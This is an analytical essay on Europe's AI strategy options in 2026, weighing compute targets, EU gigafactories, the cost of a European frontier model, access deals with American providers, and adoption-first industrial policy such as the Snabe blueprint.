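The strategy names five things for Brussels to do first, according to Stanciuc (2026), writing in The Next Web. The summary in trend.at's *Experten mit Strategie für Erfolg Europas im KI-Wettbewerb* (2026) also has five items, probably the same ones:

- form an alliance of willing member states to secure supply chains and use Europe's chokepoints
- bring frontier AI expertise and technology into European institutions
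- make it easier to build AI data centres
- protect critical infrastructure against AI-enabled threats
- make Europe the world market leader in testing and security technology for AI

The target for the data centres is to give Europe 15% of the world's AI compute by 2030, up from about 5% now. Because the world total is also growing, Europe's compute would have to more than triple. If the world total grows by a factor of G by 2030, Europe's must grow by a factor of 0.15G ÷ 0.05, or 3G.

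If the world's AI compute doubles every nine months, G is about 40 over four years, and Europe would need about 120 times its current compute. The table shows how much easier the target becomes if growth slows.

| World compute doubles every | G over four years | Europe must multiply by 3G | Europe's share of all new compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 40 | 121 | 15% |
| 12 months | 16 | 48 | 16% |
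| 18 months | 6.3 | 19 | 17% |
| 24 months | 4 | 12 | 18% |

The multiple also depends on Europe's starting share of world compute. Grimm's *Building liberal compute* puts that share at 6%, which would lower the multiple from 3G to 2.5G.

The last column is more encouraging than the multiples. Most of the compute that will exist in 2030 has yet to be built, so Europe's share will depend mainly on where companies build it. Europe would need to attract 15–18% of new compute, about three times its share of existing compute. That would still be difficult, because at the average speed of European approvals, a company applying today would get its permit at the end of 2030.

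According to trend.at, Schnitzer told reporters that Europe needs another 45 gigawatts for data centres by 2030, at a cost of around €1.3 trillion. If the 15% target requires those 45 gigawatts, it implies at least 300 gigawatts of AI data centres worldwide by then. That cost is about three-quarters of the Commission's proposal for the EU's next seven-year budget, and well above the €800 billion that the paper describes as too much for a European frontier project.

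The two sums conflict less than they seem to, because the authors expect others to pay much of the larger one. Schnitzer said that European companies could not manage it alone and that the EU should do more to attract foreign investment. A data centre can also earn money from its first customers, while a frontier project might cost hundreds of billions and still produce a second-best model. But if Americans pay for the data centres, they will own many of them, so Europe could reach 15% and still control much less than that.

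Grimm sees other benefits in having the machines nearby, including jobs, investment and the practical knowledge gained from building large data centres. These benefits would remain even if the access deal broke down, provided that local firms get a real share of the work and nobody else has a more valuable use for the electricity.

### Selective sovereignty

Three days after the strategy appeared, the law professor Anu Bradford published a related argument in the journal *Le Grand Continent*. In *Pour une souveraineté technologique sélective* (2026), she argues that Europe should choose which technologies it has to control and accept some dependence in the rest. She considers total technological sovereignty an illusion, but she also rejects resignation to vassalage. She begins with the June order, which in her view revealed the severe drawbacks of relying on American frontier AI.

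Bradford and the strategy both say that Europe can't make everything itself. The Tony Blair Institute's *Europe in the Age of AI* similarly calls self-sufficiency economically infeasible and defines sovereignty as leverage and choice rather than ownership. Deciding what to own is difficult because almost every industry can describe itself as strategic.

Europe could sensibly decide which AI work needs guaranteed foreign access by asking how much damage a sudden loss would do before a substitute was ready. It might then run routine work on models it controls and seek guaranteed access for the rest. Barczentewicz, in *EU’s AI Sovereignty Between Mythos and GLM 5.2*, thinks that a lot of large-scale, repetitive work can move to "good enough" models, and that running them in Europe would give outsiders less leverage. A tax office could sort letters with such a model for years, but a cybersecurity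 agency could not rely on one for that long if attackers had the newest model.

Barczentewicz adds that frontier models often make this possible by generating training data for smaller models and grading their output. A European fallback would therefore be easier to build while access lasts. He also warns that getting a weaker model to perform well enough sometimes costs more than it saves. Some companies would have to pay extra for independence they might never need, and they are unlikely to do so unless governments require it or share the cost.

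### Can another country's permission ever be a guarantee?

The main objection to this approach is that the state granting access can always withdraw it, and is most likely to do so in a crisis, when Europe would need the models most. A memo hosted by Uppsala University (2026) recommends instead that mid-sized economies pool their compute, energy, talent and data to develop frontier models together.

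Cristina Caffarra, a competition economist, thinks access deals would make matters worse. In *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding* (2026), she attacks Leicht's related proposal to combine American models with European industrial data and expertise. Leicht expects American companies to honour the deal because they need European sites and want a share of Europe's industrial growth. Caffarra replies that he ignores who will control the technology once the model and the factory are integrated, and she calls the result "just more dependency, moved down a level from the cloud into the factory".

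Bargaining power can shift toward a model's owner after an access deal is made. A manufacturer that has rebuilt its production around one model can't easily leave, while the model's owner may already have learned much of what it wanted from the manufacturer's data. The owner can then raise its prices without breaking any promise of access. Europe could reduce this risk by insisting that companies be able to switch between models, but that would make the deal less attractive to the American side.

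Defenders of access deals can answer that a guarantee doesn't have to be absolute to be worth having. Nobody can stop the American government from restricting exports, but Europe can attract large investments from American companies, which would then have a reason to lobby against restrictions that put those investments at risk. Building a European model would not remove the dependence either, at least at first. Mistral relies on Nvidia's chips, and any larger European project would probably need many more of them. Europe would also need foreign models during the years it took to build its own.

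This answer works best against ordinary commercial neglect, such as when a company short of chips serves Americans first. A contract and a valuable data centre could well change that decision, but they would count for much less with an American president who believed that national security was at stake. Leicht concedes this limit in *The Moonshot*, where he writes that evidence keeps mounting that the frontier is important and that America is volatile. He argues that a country that wants real sovereignty in such a world has to compete at the frontier itself.

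## The case for building European frontier models, and the price

The case for a European frontier model begins with Leicht's concession, and European leaders increasingly make the same point. In late November von der Leyen warned that dependence on foreign AI would leave Europe's progress "at the mercy of others", according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU launches €500bn AI push as Dublin defends US tech* (2026). The difficulty is the price, which *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* estimates at €800 billion for the first three years. That is more than the EU would spend on everything in three years under Costa's budget.

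### What Europe would gain

In 2025, Juijn and Janků, then at the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), argued in *Delivering the EU's AI Continent Action Plan* that Europeans will never lose access to critical AI that they develop themselves. This is nearly true, because a foreign government can't order a European company to switch off a model running in Europe. It can still stop the sale of new chips, and American companies design most of the best ones. But a European developer that could no longer buy chips would keep running the ones it had and fall behind over a year or two, which leaves time to negotiate or find another supplier. Users cut off from a foreign model can lose it the same day.

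A "European" model would probably be French or German, though, and its home government might restrict other countries' access in a crisis. In March 2020, at the start of the pandemic, Germany and France restricted exports of face masks even to other EU countries. The EU treaties also leave national security to member states. A Portuguese or Polish ministry would be safer with a copy of the weights on its own machines than with a French promise of access. Publishing the weights, as Mistral did with Large 4, would solve this problem, but doing so with a frontier model would also make it available to rivals and criminals.

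Engineers also learn things by building models that they wouldn't learn by using them. Companies rarely publish why a large training run failed or which small choices improved the data, so people learn this mostly by working where the runs happen. CFG argues that frontier research benefits from having chips and talent in one place, and that Europe's scattered resources drive its researchers to Silicon Valley, London and Beijing. A government with experienced model builders nearby could also judge a foreign model better before buying it. This is a good reason to train large models in Europe, but it doesn't show that they have to be the best in the world, since Mistral's engineers presumably learned many of the same lessons on 4,000 chips.

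The most worrying argument is that Europe's lag will probably grow if AI takes over the work of improving AI, and access deals don't cover models that companies keep for themselves. Waiting also makes entry more expensive. CFG's *Frontier AI initiative* estimates that the cost of developing a frontier model rises 3.5-fold each year. At that rate, a project that costs €10 billion today would cost €35 billion next year and more than €120 billion the year after. Supporters of a European model conclude that Europe must start now, but the same growth rate is also the best argument against starting, because Europe would have to keep paying these rising costs every year to stay at the frontier.

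### Gigafactories

So far the EU has mostly responded with plans for hardware. An AI gigafactory is a very large AI data centre that the EU plans to support with public and private money. In February 2025, von der Leyen announced €20 billion for four of them (Fortune, 2025). Two months later, in the AI Continent Action Plan, the Commission proposed up to five, each with about 100,000 advanced chips. The call for tenders, published on 30 July 2026, is for seven sites, four with at least 75,000 chips each and three with at least 100,000 each, according to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026).

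Groups of companies would build and run these sites, which the EU would not own. EuroHPC, the body through which the EU and member states jointly buy supercomputers, would buy computing time from the winning groups (EuroHPC JU, *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call*, 2026). DW (2026) reported total funding of more than €30 billion, with €10 billion from the EU and member states and the rest from private investors. Most of the public money is not yet committed. Open Future found only about €1 billion in firm EU commitments, which member states are supposed to match. Any further EU money depends on the next seven-year budget.

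The timetable has also slipped. Juijn and Janků wrote in 2025 of getting the gigafactories running within two years, which would have meant spring 2027. european.cloud (2026) reported that 18 member states had joined the procurement, that bids were due on 12 November 2026, and that EuroHPC would choose the winners in early 2027. EuroHPC then extended the deadline. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) now gives two dates, 3 December 2026 and 4 February 2027. A new site of this size seems unlikely to open before 2028.

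The seven sites would have at least 600,000 chips between them, 150 times as many as Mistral used to train Large 4. If each chip needs as much electricity as Mistral's do, the sites would draw about 1.5 gigawatts, roughly a fifth of what OpenAI is building under Stargate. CFG's *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* estimated that matching the leading companies by 2026 would take some 200,000 Nvidia GB200 superchips, which contain 400,000 AI processors in total. On paper, the gigafactories would exceed this.

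The gigafactories probably won't produce a frontier model on their own. They would arrive at least two years after the date in CFG's estimate, and the leading developers will have advanced further by then. CFG also wanted the chips on at most five campuses, with very fast links between them, so that all the chips could work on one model. The gigafactories are meant to serve start-ups, small businesses, industry, universities and public authorities, for both training and everyday use. That would help many European users, but a developer training a frontier model needs a large block of chips for months, and every other customer would have to wait.

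### The Frontier AI Initiative and the Expert Forum

Using so many chips also takes expertise. Juijn and Janků thought few European companies besides Mistral had the experience to make full use of a gigafactory. They wanted a new institution that combined research groups around Europe with a strong in-house team.

The European Frontier AI Initiative comes closest to this. France, Germany and the Commission planned it as the best-funded non-profit frontier AI project in the world, which is less ambitious than it sounds because the leading developers raise their money as companies. According to CFG, the initiative would use public and private money to develop more capable and reliable models, and would hand its successes to private investors once they were ready to take over. CFG also considers it the right place for security-sensitive research that companies have little reason to do. It was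 due to launch in the first quarter of 2026, but in July the AI Office was still promising updates.

The AI Office has consulted more than 100 experts through its Expert Forum on Frontier AI, which first met in April 2026. They come from AI developers, investors, industry, universities, think tanks and governments. The European Commission's *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings on EU competitiveness* (2026) summarises their findings, which support parts of the case for building. The experts called non-frontier models an imperfect substitute for frontier ones, warned that the next one to two years could be decisive, and wanted ambitious targets for 2030.

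The experts stressed, however, that private investment drives frontier development around the world, so Europe should first remove the obstacles that keep investors away. They considered compute and the energy to power it the most urgent, and also named growth capital, the recruitment of researchers, and legal certainty about the use of copyrighted and personal data in training. Only some of them also wanted selective public investment in risky technology. Developers and investors would benefit from many of these measures, but that doesn't make the diagnosis wrong, because a publicly funded laboratory would also need a grid connection to train a frontier model.

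### From the June package to €500 billion

The Commission took up some of this in its Tech Sovereignty Package of June 2026. The main proposal for AI is a Cloud and AI Development Act, which the Commission hopes will triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years, partly through faster permits. It expects this to require €200 billion by 2036, mostly from private investors, according to Science|Business' *Europe 2031 scenario offers stark message about consequences of European inaction* (2026). Juijn, who has since moved to the Arq Foundation, told the outlet that large American cloud companies were spending that much in one quarter. He welcomed the faster permits but feared they were "too little, too late".

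The act would also sort cloud and AI services for the public sector into four tiers of sovereignty, with stricter tiers for more sensitive uses. The Commission says the "sovereign" services of American companies don't solve the main problem, because foreign laws still apply to them and the provider might still degrade or interrupt the service. Strict upper tiers could therefore give European developers some customers that American companies can't easily take. But Parliament and the Council still have to approve the act, and the proposal leaves American companies plenty of room to expand in Europe.

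Customers are a large part of what European developers want. In their October letter, the signatories of The54 asked the EU to direct its existing IT budgets towards European AI providers, and asked governments to act as anchor customers, early large buyers that give a young company a steady income. trend's *EU braucht 500 Milliarden Euro für KI-Wettbewerb* (2026) reported a similar view from French President Emmanuel Macron, who said after a summit in Dublin on 13 November that companies should get their first big orders in Europe if Europe wants them to grow there. Public orders could support a company like Mistral for a few years while it improved, but a hospital or tax office that must buy European may end up with a weaker model.

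The rest of The54's letter is about making Europe a better place to build AI companies and do research. The signatories want a company to be able to register once and follow one set of rules across the EU, and they want more pension and insurance money to go into growing companies. They also ask for new research institutions devoted entirely to AI, modelled on Europe's ELLIS Institutes, with joint long-term funding from the EU and member states. In their chapter on investment, they call for an AI budget "at a scale visible from Washington and Beijing" but don't name a sum.

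In Dublin, where Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, had addressed the leaders, von der Leyen said Europe would need at least €500 billion. She promised a financing proposal for the leaders' next meeting. Reports differ on what the money is for. Trend mentioned compute and Europe's own frontier models, while Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) linked the sum to technological sovereignty more broadly. By the end of November, von der Leyen was counting energy and the mining of minerals for chips in the total, and she said most of the money would be private.

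Costa also wants Europe to develop its own competitive models, according to Anadolu's *AB yapay zekada teknolojik bağımsızlığın yolunu arıyor*, and leaders will discuss AI again on 5 February 2027. Euronews' *Macron startet Europas Offensive gegen USA und China im KI-Wettlauf* (2026) reported on 3 December that eight European groups had already agreed in Paris to work together on AI.

Announcements like these do not necessarily bring new money. In 2018 the Commission set a goal of investing at least €1 billion a year in AI, and Open Future's *Private Investors are Steering Europe's AI Race* points out that the Commission later presented the same amount as a new milestone in its Apply AI Strategy. Most of that money came from existing programmes. The €500 billion is an estimate of what Europe needs, and nobody has yet committed to paying it.

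### Sharing the cost with partner countries

CFG's *CERN for AI* proposes sharing the cost through a joint institution, named after the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva that 25 countries run together. The institution would pursue several lines of research at once, all aimed at trustworthy AI, and would have frontier-scale compute and an entrepreneurial leader. The EU, member countries and companies would fund it, with some income from licences and from renting out chips. CFG also suggests bringing in Canada, Switzerland and Britain.

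Sharing the cost with other countries would help, though perhaps less than people hope. Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea together have an economy about 60% the size of the EU's. If all four joined and everyone paid in proportion to the size of their economy, the EU's share of an €800 billion project would fall to about €500 billion. Britain would also bring expertise that money can't quickly buy, since many of the people who have trained frontier models live in London. But most of them work for Google DeepMind, and a public institution would have to persuade them to leave.

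CERN is only a partial model, because its physicists publish their results and no government fears that a neighbour will use those results against it. A frontier AI model is worth stealing, and each partner would worry about who controls it in a crisis. If the computers were in Britain, the British government could in principle restrict exports to the EU, which is the problem Europe wanted to escape. Each partner would therefore need its own copy of the weights, and every extra copy is another target for spies. Juijn and Janků want one gigafactory to meet Security Level 4 on a scale developed by RAND, which means protection against well-resourced attackers. No leading developer had reached that level when they wrote.

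Making decisions could be just as hard. CFG rightly warns against governing the institution by consensus. A laboratory that needs a dozen ministries to agree before it abandons a failed approach will lose to a company that can do so in an afternoon. Governments that fund a frontier project also like some of the money to be spent at home, but splitting the project's chips evenly among ten countries would make them less useful.

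### What €800 billion would buy

In early 2025, CFG's *Building CERN for AI* estimated that a CERN for AI would need €30–35 billion over its first three years. The strategy's September 2026 estimate for the same length of time is about 25 times as high. If development costs grow by a factor of 3.5 a year, the time between the two estimates explains a factor of about seven. The rest is probably because CFG was pricing a research institution, while the strategy was pricing a rival to the leading American companies.

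If the strategy's larger figure, €800 billion, all went on data centres, it would buy about 28 gigawatts, or four Stargates. This assumes €29 billion per gigawatt, based on Schnitzer's estimate of €1.3 trillion for 45 gigawatts, which medianet's *Experten legen Strategie für Erfolg Europas im KI-Wettbewerb vor* (2026) also reported. Running the data centres around the clock would take about 245 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, nearly a tenth of what the EU consumes now. At €100 per megawatt-hour, the power would cost around €25 billion a year, and 5,000 researchers and engineers at €1 million each would add €5 billion. Since the sites would open gradually, power and salaries would probably take less than a tenth of the total, leaving the rest for chips and the buildings around them.

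The strategy's estimate is about what Europe would need to match the spending of one of the largest American technology companies for three years. Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, an average of roughly €150 billion each. If a company spent €150 billion in 2026 and increased its spending by a third in each of the next three years, it would spend about €820 billion from 2027 to 2029.

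| | Total | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| Serious frontier attempt, 3 years (Nič) | €800 billion | €267 billion |
| Entire EU budget, Costa's proposal, 7 years | €1.78 trillion | €254 billion |
| European Competitiveness Fund, Commission's proposal, 7 years | €234 billion | €33 billion |
| One large American cloud company, 2026 (average of four) | €150 billion | €150 billion |
| CERN for AI, first 3 years (CFG) | €30–35 billion | €10–12 billion |

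The EU budget can't pay for this, but Europe as a whole could if its governments wanted it enough. At €267 billion a year, it would take about 1.3% of the EU's gross national income, while most EU members have promised NATO to spend 3.5% of GDP on core defence by 2035. The EU has also agreed to joint borrowing on this scale once before, for its €807 billion pandemic recovery programme. But that money went to all 27 countries during an emergency everyone could see. A frontier project would put most of its money into a few places with good grid connections, to prepare for something many voters and ministers don't expect to happen.

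The €800 billion estimate may well be too high. OpenAI and Anthropic reached the frontier with far less, largely by renting data centres that other companies had paid for, and Chinese developers are only months behind with a fraction of America's compute. It looks more like the price of matching an American giant's scale than the minimum price of an excellent model. The estimate also does not subtract revenue. Because chips are scarce, a European project could rent out spare ones, and it could sell its model if it was good enough.

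But the price is also likely to rise while Europe decides. In February 2025, the Groupe d'études géopolitiques (2025), a French research group, calculated that Europe would need 20 gigawatts to have 16% of the world's AI compute by 2030. Nineteen months later, Schnitzer's figure for a similar share was more than twice as high. At her cost per gigawatt, the gigafactories' 1.5 gigawatts would come to about €43 billion, so even they look underfunded. Even with enough money, a three-year project could run out of time before its main sites had permission to open, because approvals for new data centres take an average of four years.

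Von der Leyen's €500 billion falls between these figures. It is less than the strategy's price for a serious attempt, and it has to cover chips, minerals and energy as well as models. The strategy's warning against half-hearted attempts, which Nič reports, seems right for a state-backed laboratory that spends €50 billion on a second-rate model that ministries then have to use. It applies much less to power lines and data centres, because Europeans will need those whichever model they run.

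### Cheaper routes

Training a model some months behind the frontier costs far less. At €29 billion per gigawatt, a 10-megawatt cluster like the one Mistral used for Large 4 would cost about €290 million. Experiments, salaries and the chips that serve customers could raise the total tenfold, to about €3 billion, the size of Mistral's September funding round. For this price Europe gets engineers who know how to train large models and a fallback model that no foreign government can switch off. It also gets some bargaining power, because having a decent alternative lets it refuse a bad offer.

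A follower's model wouldn't protect a power company from attackers who have the newest model, and it would earn much less than a frontier model. Followers also depend on the leaders' published methods, open-weight models and paid services. If the Americans and Chinese cut off all three, a company six months behind today could be much further behind in a year or two. Following is probably still the best-value option, because each additional billion buys much more at this level than at the frontier.

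Specialised models are another way to save money. In October 2024, Bruegel's *Catch-up with the US or prosper below the tech frontier?* already argued that catching up would cost too much for EU budgets and recommended models below the frontier, which need far less compute. A specialised model can be the best in the world at something valuable. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, has been more useful to biologists than any chatbot of its time. European factories and hospitals hold large amounts of data that could support similar models.

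Specialisation works best where the data are unusual and the task is narrow. In law, programming or office work, the next general model may do the job better than a company's specialised one. Many specialised models are adapted from general ones, so Europe would still need a general model it could keep using, whether its own or a foreign open-weight one. Even excellent models for factories and clinics wouldn't give a government the broad research or cyber abilities that make frontier AI strategically important.

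A third option is to look for a different technical approach that might make the American lead in chips matter less. The French researcher Yann LeCun, for example, works on world models, which are meant to represent the physical environment and could be useful in robotics. Juijn supports such bets, even though he thinks Europe should assume that it has by default lost the race to build today's kind of frontier model. In 2025, he and Janků still hoped the gigafactories could be a game-changer.

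Such bets are cheap to start. SPRIND, the German government's agency for breakthrough innovation, is running a €125 million contest for new frontier laboratories, according to Silicon Forward's *Europe's €125M Next Frontier AI Initiative*. The three finalists would get €15.5 million each in the last stage, and SPRIND expects each to raise another €250 million to €1 billion from investors. The contest costs less than one six-thousandth of the strategy's €800 billion, so even a small chance of success could justify it.

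Most of these laboratories will probably fail, and Europe might not benefit from those that succeed. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, but OpenAI, then a much smaller company, turned it into ChatGPT. If a laboratory in Munich or Paris found the next such idea, American companies could copy it within months and run it on far more chips. Europe would benefit only if the inventors kept their lead long enough to find customers and had somewhere in Europe to train larger versions.

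## The case for putting adoption and industry first

Supporters of putting adoption first think Europe will gain most by using AI well in its factories, hospitals and offices, whoever makes it. Google invented the transformer but OpenAI made it famous, so perhaps Europe doesn't need to invent the next breakthrough to benefit from it. A commentary in Fortune (2025) argued that European companies could be the first to build AI deeply into their work, using data only they have. The World Economic Forum's *Why targeting specific industry needs can make Europe an AI powerhouse* recommends cheap, practical tools, such as models trained on tables of figures instead of text. Such models are also easier to audit, which matters to manufacturers that are liable for their products.

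Wider use of AI could bring Europe a large economic gain. The eurozone's economy has grown by only about 1% a year over the past two decades, according to B.T.'s *Europa har 12 til 18 måneder til at komme med i AI-kapløbet* (2026). If AI raised the EU's annual growth from 1% to 1.5%, its economy after ten years would be about 5% larger than it would otherwise have been, a gain of roughly €1 trillion a year. Nobody knows whether AI will do this, but the prospect helps explain why adoption appeals to governments that can't fund an €800 billion frontier project.

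### What decided earlier shifts of power

The best historical support for this view comes from *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) by Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University. Ding studies general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which keep improving and which many industries can use. He argues that the larger gains come when ordinary industries adopt these technologies, and that the usual account of how countries rise puts too much weight on inventing the newest products and dominating the industries that make them. Adoption takes decades because firms have to retrain staff, reorganise production and agree on standards. In his account, the country that does this fastest grows faster than its rivals and can later turn its wealth into military power.

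One of Ding's cases is the rise of the United States before the First World War. Germany had the world's best chemists and made most of its synthetic dyes, but the United States overtook Britain as the leading economy. Ding credits the spread of machine tools and interchangeable parts, which workers could assemble without filing each one to fit. These methods spread from firearms to sewing machines, bicycles and eventually cars. American colleges trained large numbers of practical engineers, and manufacturers agreed on standard sizes for screws and other parts, so factories could easily adopt methods that had worked elsewhere.

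By this standard, Europe's many engineers with basic AI skills matter more than its shortage of elite researchers. But Ding's evidence comes from only a few industrial revolutions, and in the second the United States made most of its own machine tools. A provider can also switch off an AI model, which a foreign supplier couldn't do to a lathe it had sold.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan reach a similar conclusion about the present in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on its capabilities. If they are right, Europe may lose fairly little by lagging in models. A hospital that needs three years to change how it schedules operations is delayed much more by its own procedures than by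 using a model that is six months old.

They still want governments to reform institutions, and they consider society's resilience to shocks the most neglected defence against AI risks. For Europe, this suggests working on hospital procurement, professional training and old government software, which get much less attention than new data centres.

### The Snabe blueprint

The EU's newest plan of this kind comes from Jim Hagemann Snabe, the Danish chairman of Siemens, whom the Commission appointed as its special envoy for industrial AI in June 2026. He had planned to report in March 2027, but AI was moving so fast that he gave von der Leyen a shorter blueprint on 30 November. He concludes that Europe is far behind the United States and China in developing AI but can still benefit greatly from using it. Von der Leyen largely agrees, telling reporters that Europe was "perhaps" behind in building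 the most advanced models but very well placed to use AI, and citing robots that already weed fields in France.

Snabe proposes ten interventions, which he calls game changers. The News International's *EU unveils ‘industrial AI blueprint’ to lead global race* (2026) lists them:

| Priority fields | Underlying technology |
|---|---|
| Health and pharmaceuticals: preventive and personalised care | AI models: globally competitive capabilities |
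| Transport: AI-powered and autonomous vehicles | Governance: choice, auditability and human control |
| Advanced manufacturing: greater competitiveness | Compute: more capacity, built "the European way" |
| Farming and food: resilient, connected production | Semiconductors: next-generation chips |
| Defence and space: next-generation systems | |
| Robotics: a new industrial opportunity | |

Each intervention has a goal for 2030 and steps for the next 12 months, according to EUbusiness' *Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth* (2026). Snabe also names four conditions for success: simpler rules, more data sharing, certification of AI models and targeted finance. For example, a small hospital that can't test a diagnostic model itself might buy one sooner if a trusted body had certified it.

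The right-hand column mostly lists things for Europe to build. Snabe wants to raise Europe's share of the world's AI compute from under 5% to 15% by 2030, the same target as in *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe*. He also wants a European company that designs chips, and European models for research and cybersecurity. So even the EU's leading advocate of adoption doesn't think Europe can leave developing the technology entirely to others.

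Gaveas (2026) reports in *Στη φον ντερ Λάιεν η έκθεση για τον μετασχηματισμό οικονομίας και κοινωνίας* that the blueprint also proposes reforming taxation and the welfare state. European welfare states get much of their money from taxes and contributions on wages, so they would lose income if AI shifted a lot of earnings from workers to the owners of software and machines, just as more people needed retraining or benefits. Riso (2026) points out in *Who benefits from AI depends on how it is governed* that real wages lagged behind productivity for decades during the Industrial Revolution. Snabe would start by using AI where workers are scarce, and thinks some employees will need a new plan, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Von der Leyens KI-Berater will unmenschliche Jobs ersetzen* (2026). But member states control most taxation and welfare policy, so the Commission can do little about either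 on its own.

In the blueprint, Snabe estimates that Europe has 12 to 18 months to create enough momentum and direction to be among the leaders in responsible industrial AI. This is Snabe's most quoted claim. Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026) presents it as a deadline for catching up, which would be hopeless given how long Europe takes to approve a data centre. Snabe's goal is more modest, but the estimate is still a judgement, and no obvious event marks the end of the period. The timetable for the next EU budget is a firmer reason to hurry.

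The blueprint is not currently binding. The Commission is reviewing it and will take comments until 22 January 2027. Some critics also object to its author, Siemens chairman Snabe. Siemens had helped to roll back parts of the AI Act weeks before the Commission appointed him, according to *Von der Leyen's AI envoy pick draws conflict-of-interest fire* (Stan, 2026). The company sells industrial software and automation, so it could profit from both subsidies for AI in factories and simpler rules. Snabe may still be right about both policies, and few people without such ties know the business as well, but the Commission should get a second opinion from someone without a commercial interest in them.

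### The Apply AI Strategy

Much of Snabe's plan resembles one the EU already has. The European Commission's *Apply AI Strategy*, published in October 2025, covers ten industrial sectors and the public sector. It asks organisations to adopt an "AI first" policy of considering AI whenever they have a problem to solve, and to build on European products where they can. The Commission promised about €1 billion for this.

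The Commission plans screening centres that use AI to find cancer and heart disease early, and a drug-discovery contest whose winner gets computing time and help reaching the market. In manufacturing, it wants trusted third parties to pool data from competing companies, so that developers have enough to train a model without any company seeing its rivals' secrets. It would also fund "acceleration pipelines" to move tools from the laboratory to the factory floor.

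€1 billion is a small sum for changing how European industry works. Divided among the EU's 2.2 million manufacturers alone, it would come to about €450 each. The Commission could achieve more by spending it on things that many companies can share, such as pooled data and test sites, or on a few projects that others copy.

The strategy has few clear results after 14 months. It created a forum for companies, researchers and public bodies, and promised an observatory to track AI's effects, but neither puts a working tool into a hospital. Business use of AI has risen quickly. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, found that 20% of EU businesses with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% in 2024. Little of this rise can be due to the strategy, because most businesses must have answered the 2025 survey before the strategy came out.

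Europe is far behind China in installing industrial robots. China installed about 276,000 in 2023, according to the International Federation of Robotics. Europe installed more than 90,000 that year, a figure the Commission cites to place Europe at the forefront of robotics.

### How much Europe really uses AI

A quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). That is slightly higher than Eurostat's figure for the EU, but it is also about a year newer. If the EU's share rose by another 6.5 points in that year, the two are now about equal.

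The European Investment Bank avoids part of this problem by asking European and American firms the same questions. For individuals, Microsoft estimates how many working-age people use generative AI, partly from data its own software collects.

| Measure | EU | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Businesses using AI, official surveys | 20% (2025) | about 25% (late 2026) | – |
| Firms using AI, European Investment Bank, 2025 | 37% | 36% | – |
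| Working-age people using AI, Microsoft, second half of 2025 | 44% (France), 29% (Germany) | 28% | 16% |

The investment bank's figure for the EU is almost twice Eurostat's for the same year. Survey results depend heavily on which companies are asked. In Eurostat's data, 55% of large companies used AI but only 17% of small ones, so a sample with more large companies gives a higher total. Results also depend on the wording of the question. In late 2025 the Census Bureau stopped asking whether businesses used AI to produce goods or services and began asking whether they used it in any business function. The share that said yes rose by more than half.

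A yes also tells us little about how a company uses AI. A law firm with one chatbot subscription counts the same as a factory that has redesigned its production line. The investment bank found that American users were more likely than European ones to have AI in several parts of the business, so the US may be ahead even where the totals are similar. Surveys that count workers instead of companies give different results. In a Gallup survey from the third quarter of 2026, 53% of American employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily.

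The Chinese figure is probably much too low, because Microsoft sees little of what people do in Chinese apps. An official Chinese count found 515 million users of generative AI in mid-2025, more than a third of the population. Neither number shows how many Chinese factories use AI. The Chinese government takes adoption seriously, since its AI Plus plan aims for AI agents and smart devices to reach 70% penetration by 2027.

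In *The EU Needs Dedicated Capacity to Track AI's Impact on Jobs*, Goodger and Wierzbicka (2026) argue that AI companies should share usage data with researchers, because businesses' own reports of their AI use are unreliable and AI companies know who uses their models and for what. Until that happens, comparisons between EU countries may be the most useful, because Eurostat asks the same questions in all of them. In 2025, 42% of Danish businesses used AI, compared with only 5% of Romanian ones. That gap is much wider than any plausible gap between the EU and the United States. Because Danish and Romanian businesses operate under the same EU rules, those rules can't be the main reason Romania is behind, although they may slow adoption in both countries.

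### Would adoption make Europe more dependent?

The more a company relies on AI, the more it loses if someone takes the AI away. An insurer that uses a model to draft letters can go back to writing them, but one that has let its claims staff go and rebuilt its systems around the model can't quickly return to working without it. Riso cites the American order of June 2026 as proof that Europe's access can disappear suddenly. The AI Now Institute had already asked in *Redirecting Europe’s AI Industrial Policy* (2024) whether Europe's dependence on a few dominant companies was still reversible.

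Supporters of adoption can reply that staying away from AI would leave Europe poorer and less experienced without making it independent. A company that already knows how to test models and fit them into its work can replace a model it loses access to faster than a company starting from nothing. Greater independence could also increase adoption. McKinsey's *Accelerating Europe's AI adoption* finds that worries about trust, security and dependence on other countries are the biggest obstacles to using AI in Europe, which suggests that more companies would adopt it if they had a fallback they could run themselves.

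Such a fallback could do most routine work, but not work that requires a frontier model. Companies could also switch more easily if they kept their data and instructions in formats that another model can use, and governments could require such formats when they buy AI.

### Could AI move too fast for adoption to matter?

In Ding's historical cases, technology changed slowly enough that countries had decades to learn to use it. If AI takes over much of AI research, the best models might improve more in one year than a European manufacturer can absorb in five. The models' owners might also profit more from using them than from selling access. A company whose AI could design better drugs or machines than anyone else's might compete with European industry instead of supplying it. Forecasters disagree about how soon any of this could happen.

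Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan take automated AI research seriously, but they don't assume that it ends in superintelligence. They see AI improving faster at tasks whose results a computer can check than at open-ended ones. Much of the economy's work is open-ended, and a lot of it is also physical. If an AI designed a thousand promising drugs in a week, people would still have to test them on patients and build factories to make them. Countries that can run trials and approve factories quickly would gain more from such an AI, so faster AI progress makes some of the reforms needed for adoption more valuable.

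Better models might also do some of the work of adoption. An agent that can learn a company's old software and rewrite it would remove one of the slowest steps. That would help late starters such as Romania, but it would also reduce the advantage of starting early, which is a large part of the case for putting adoption first.

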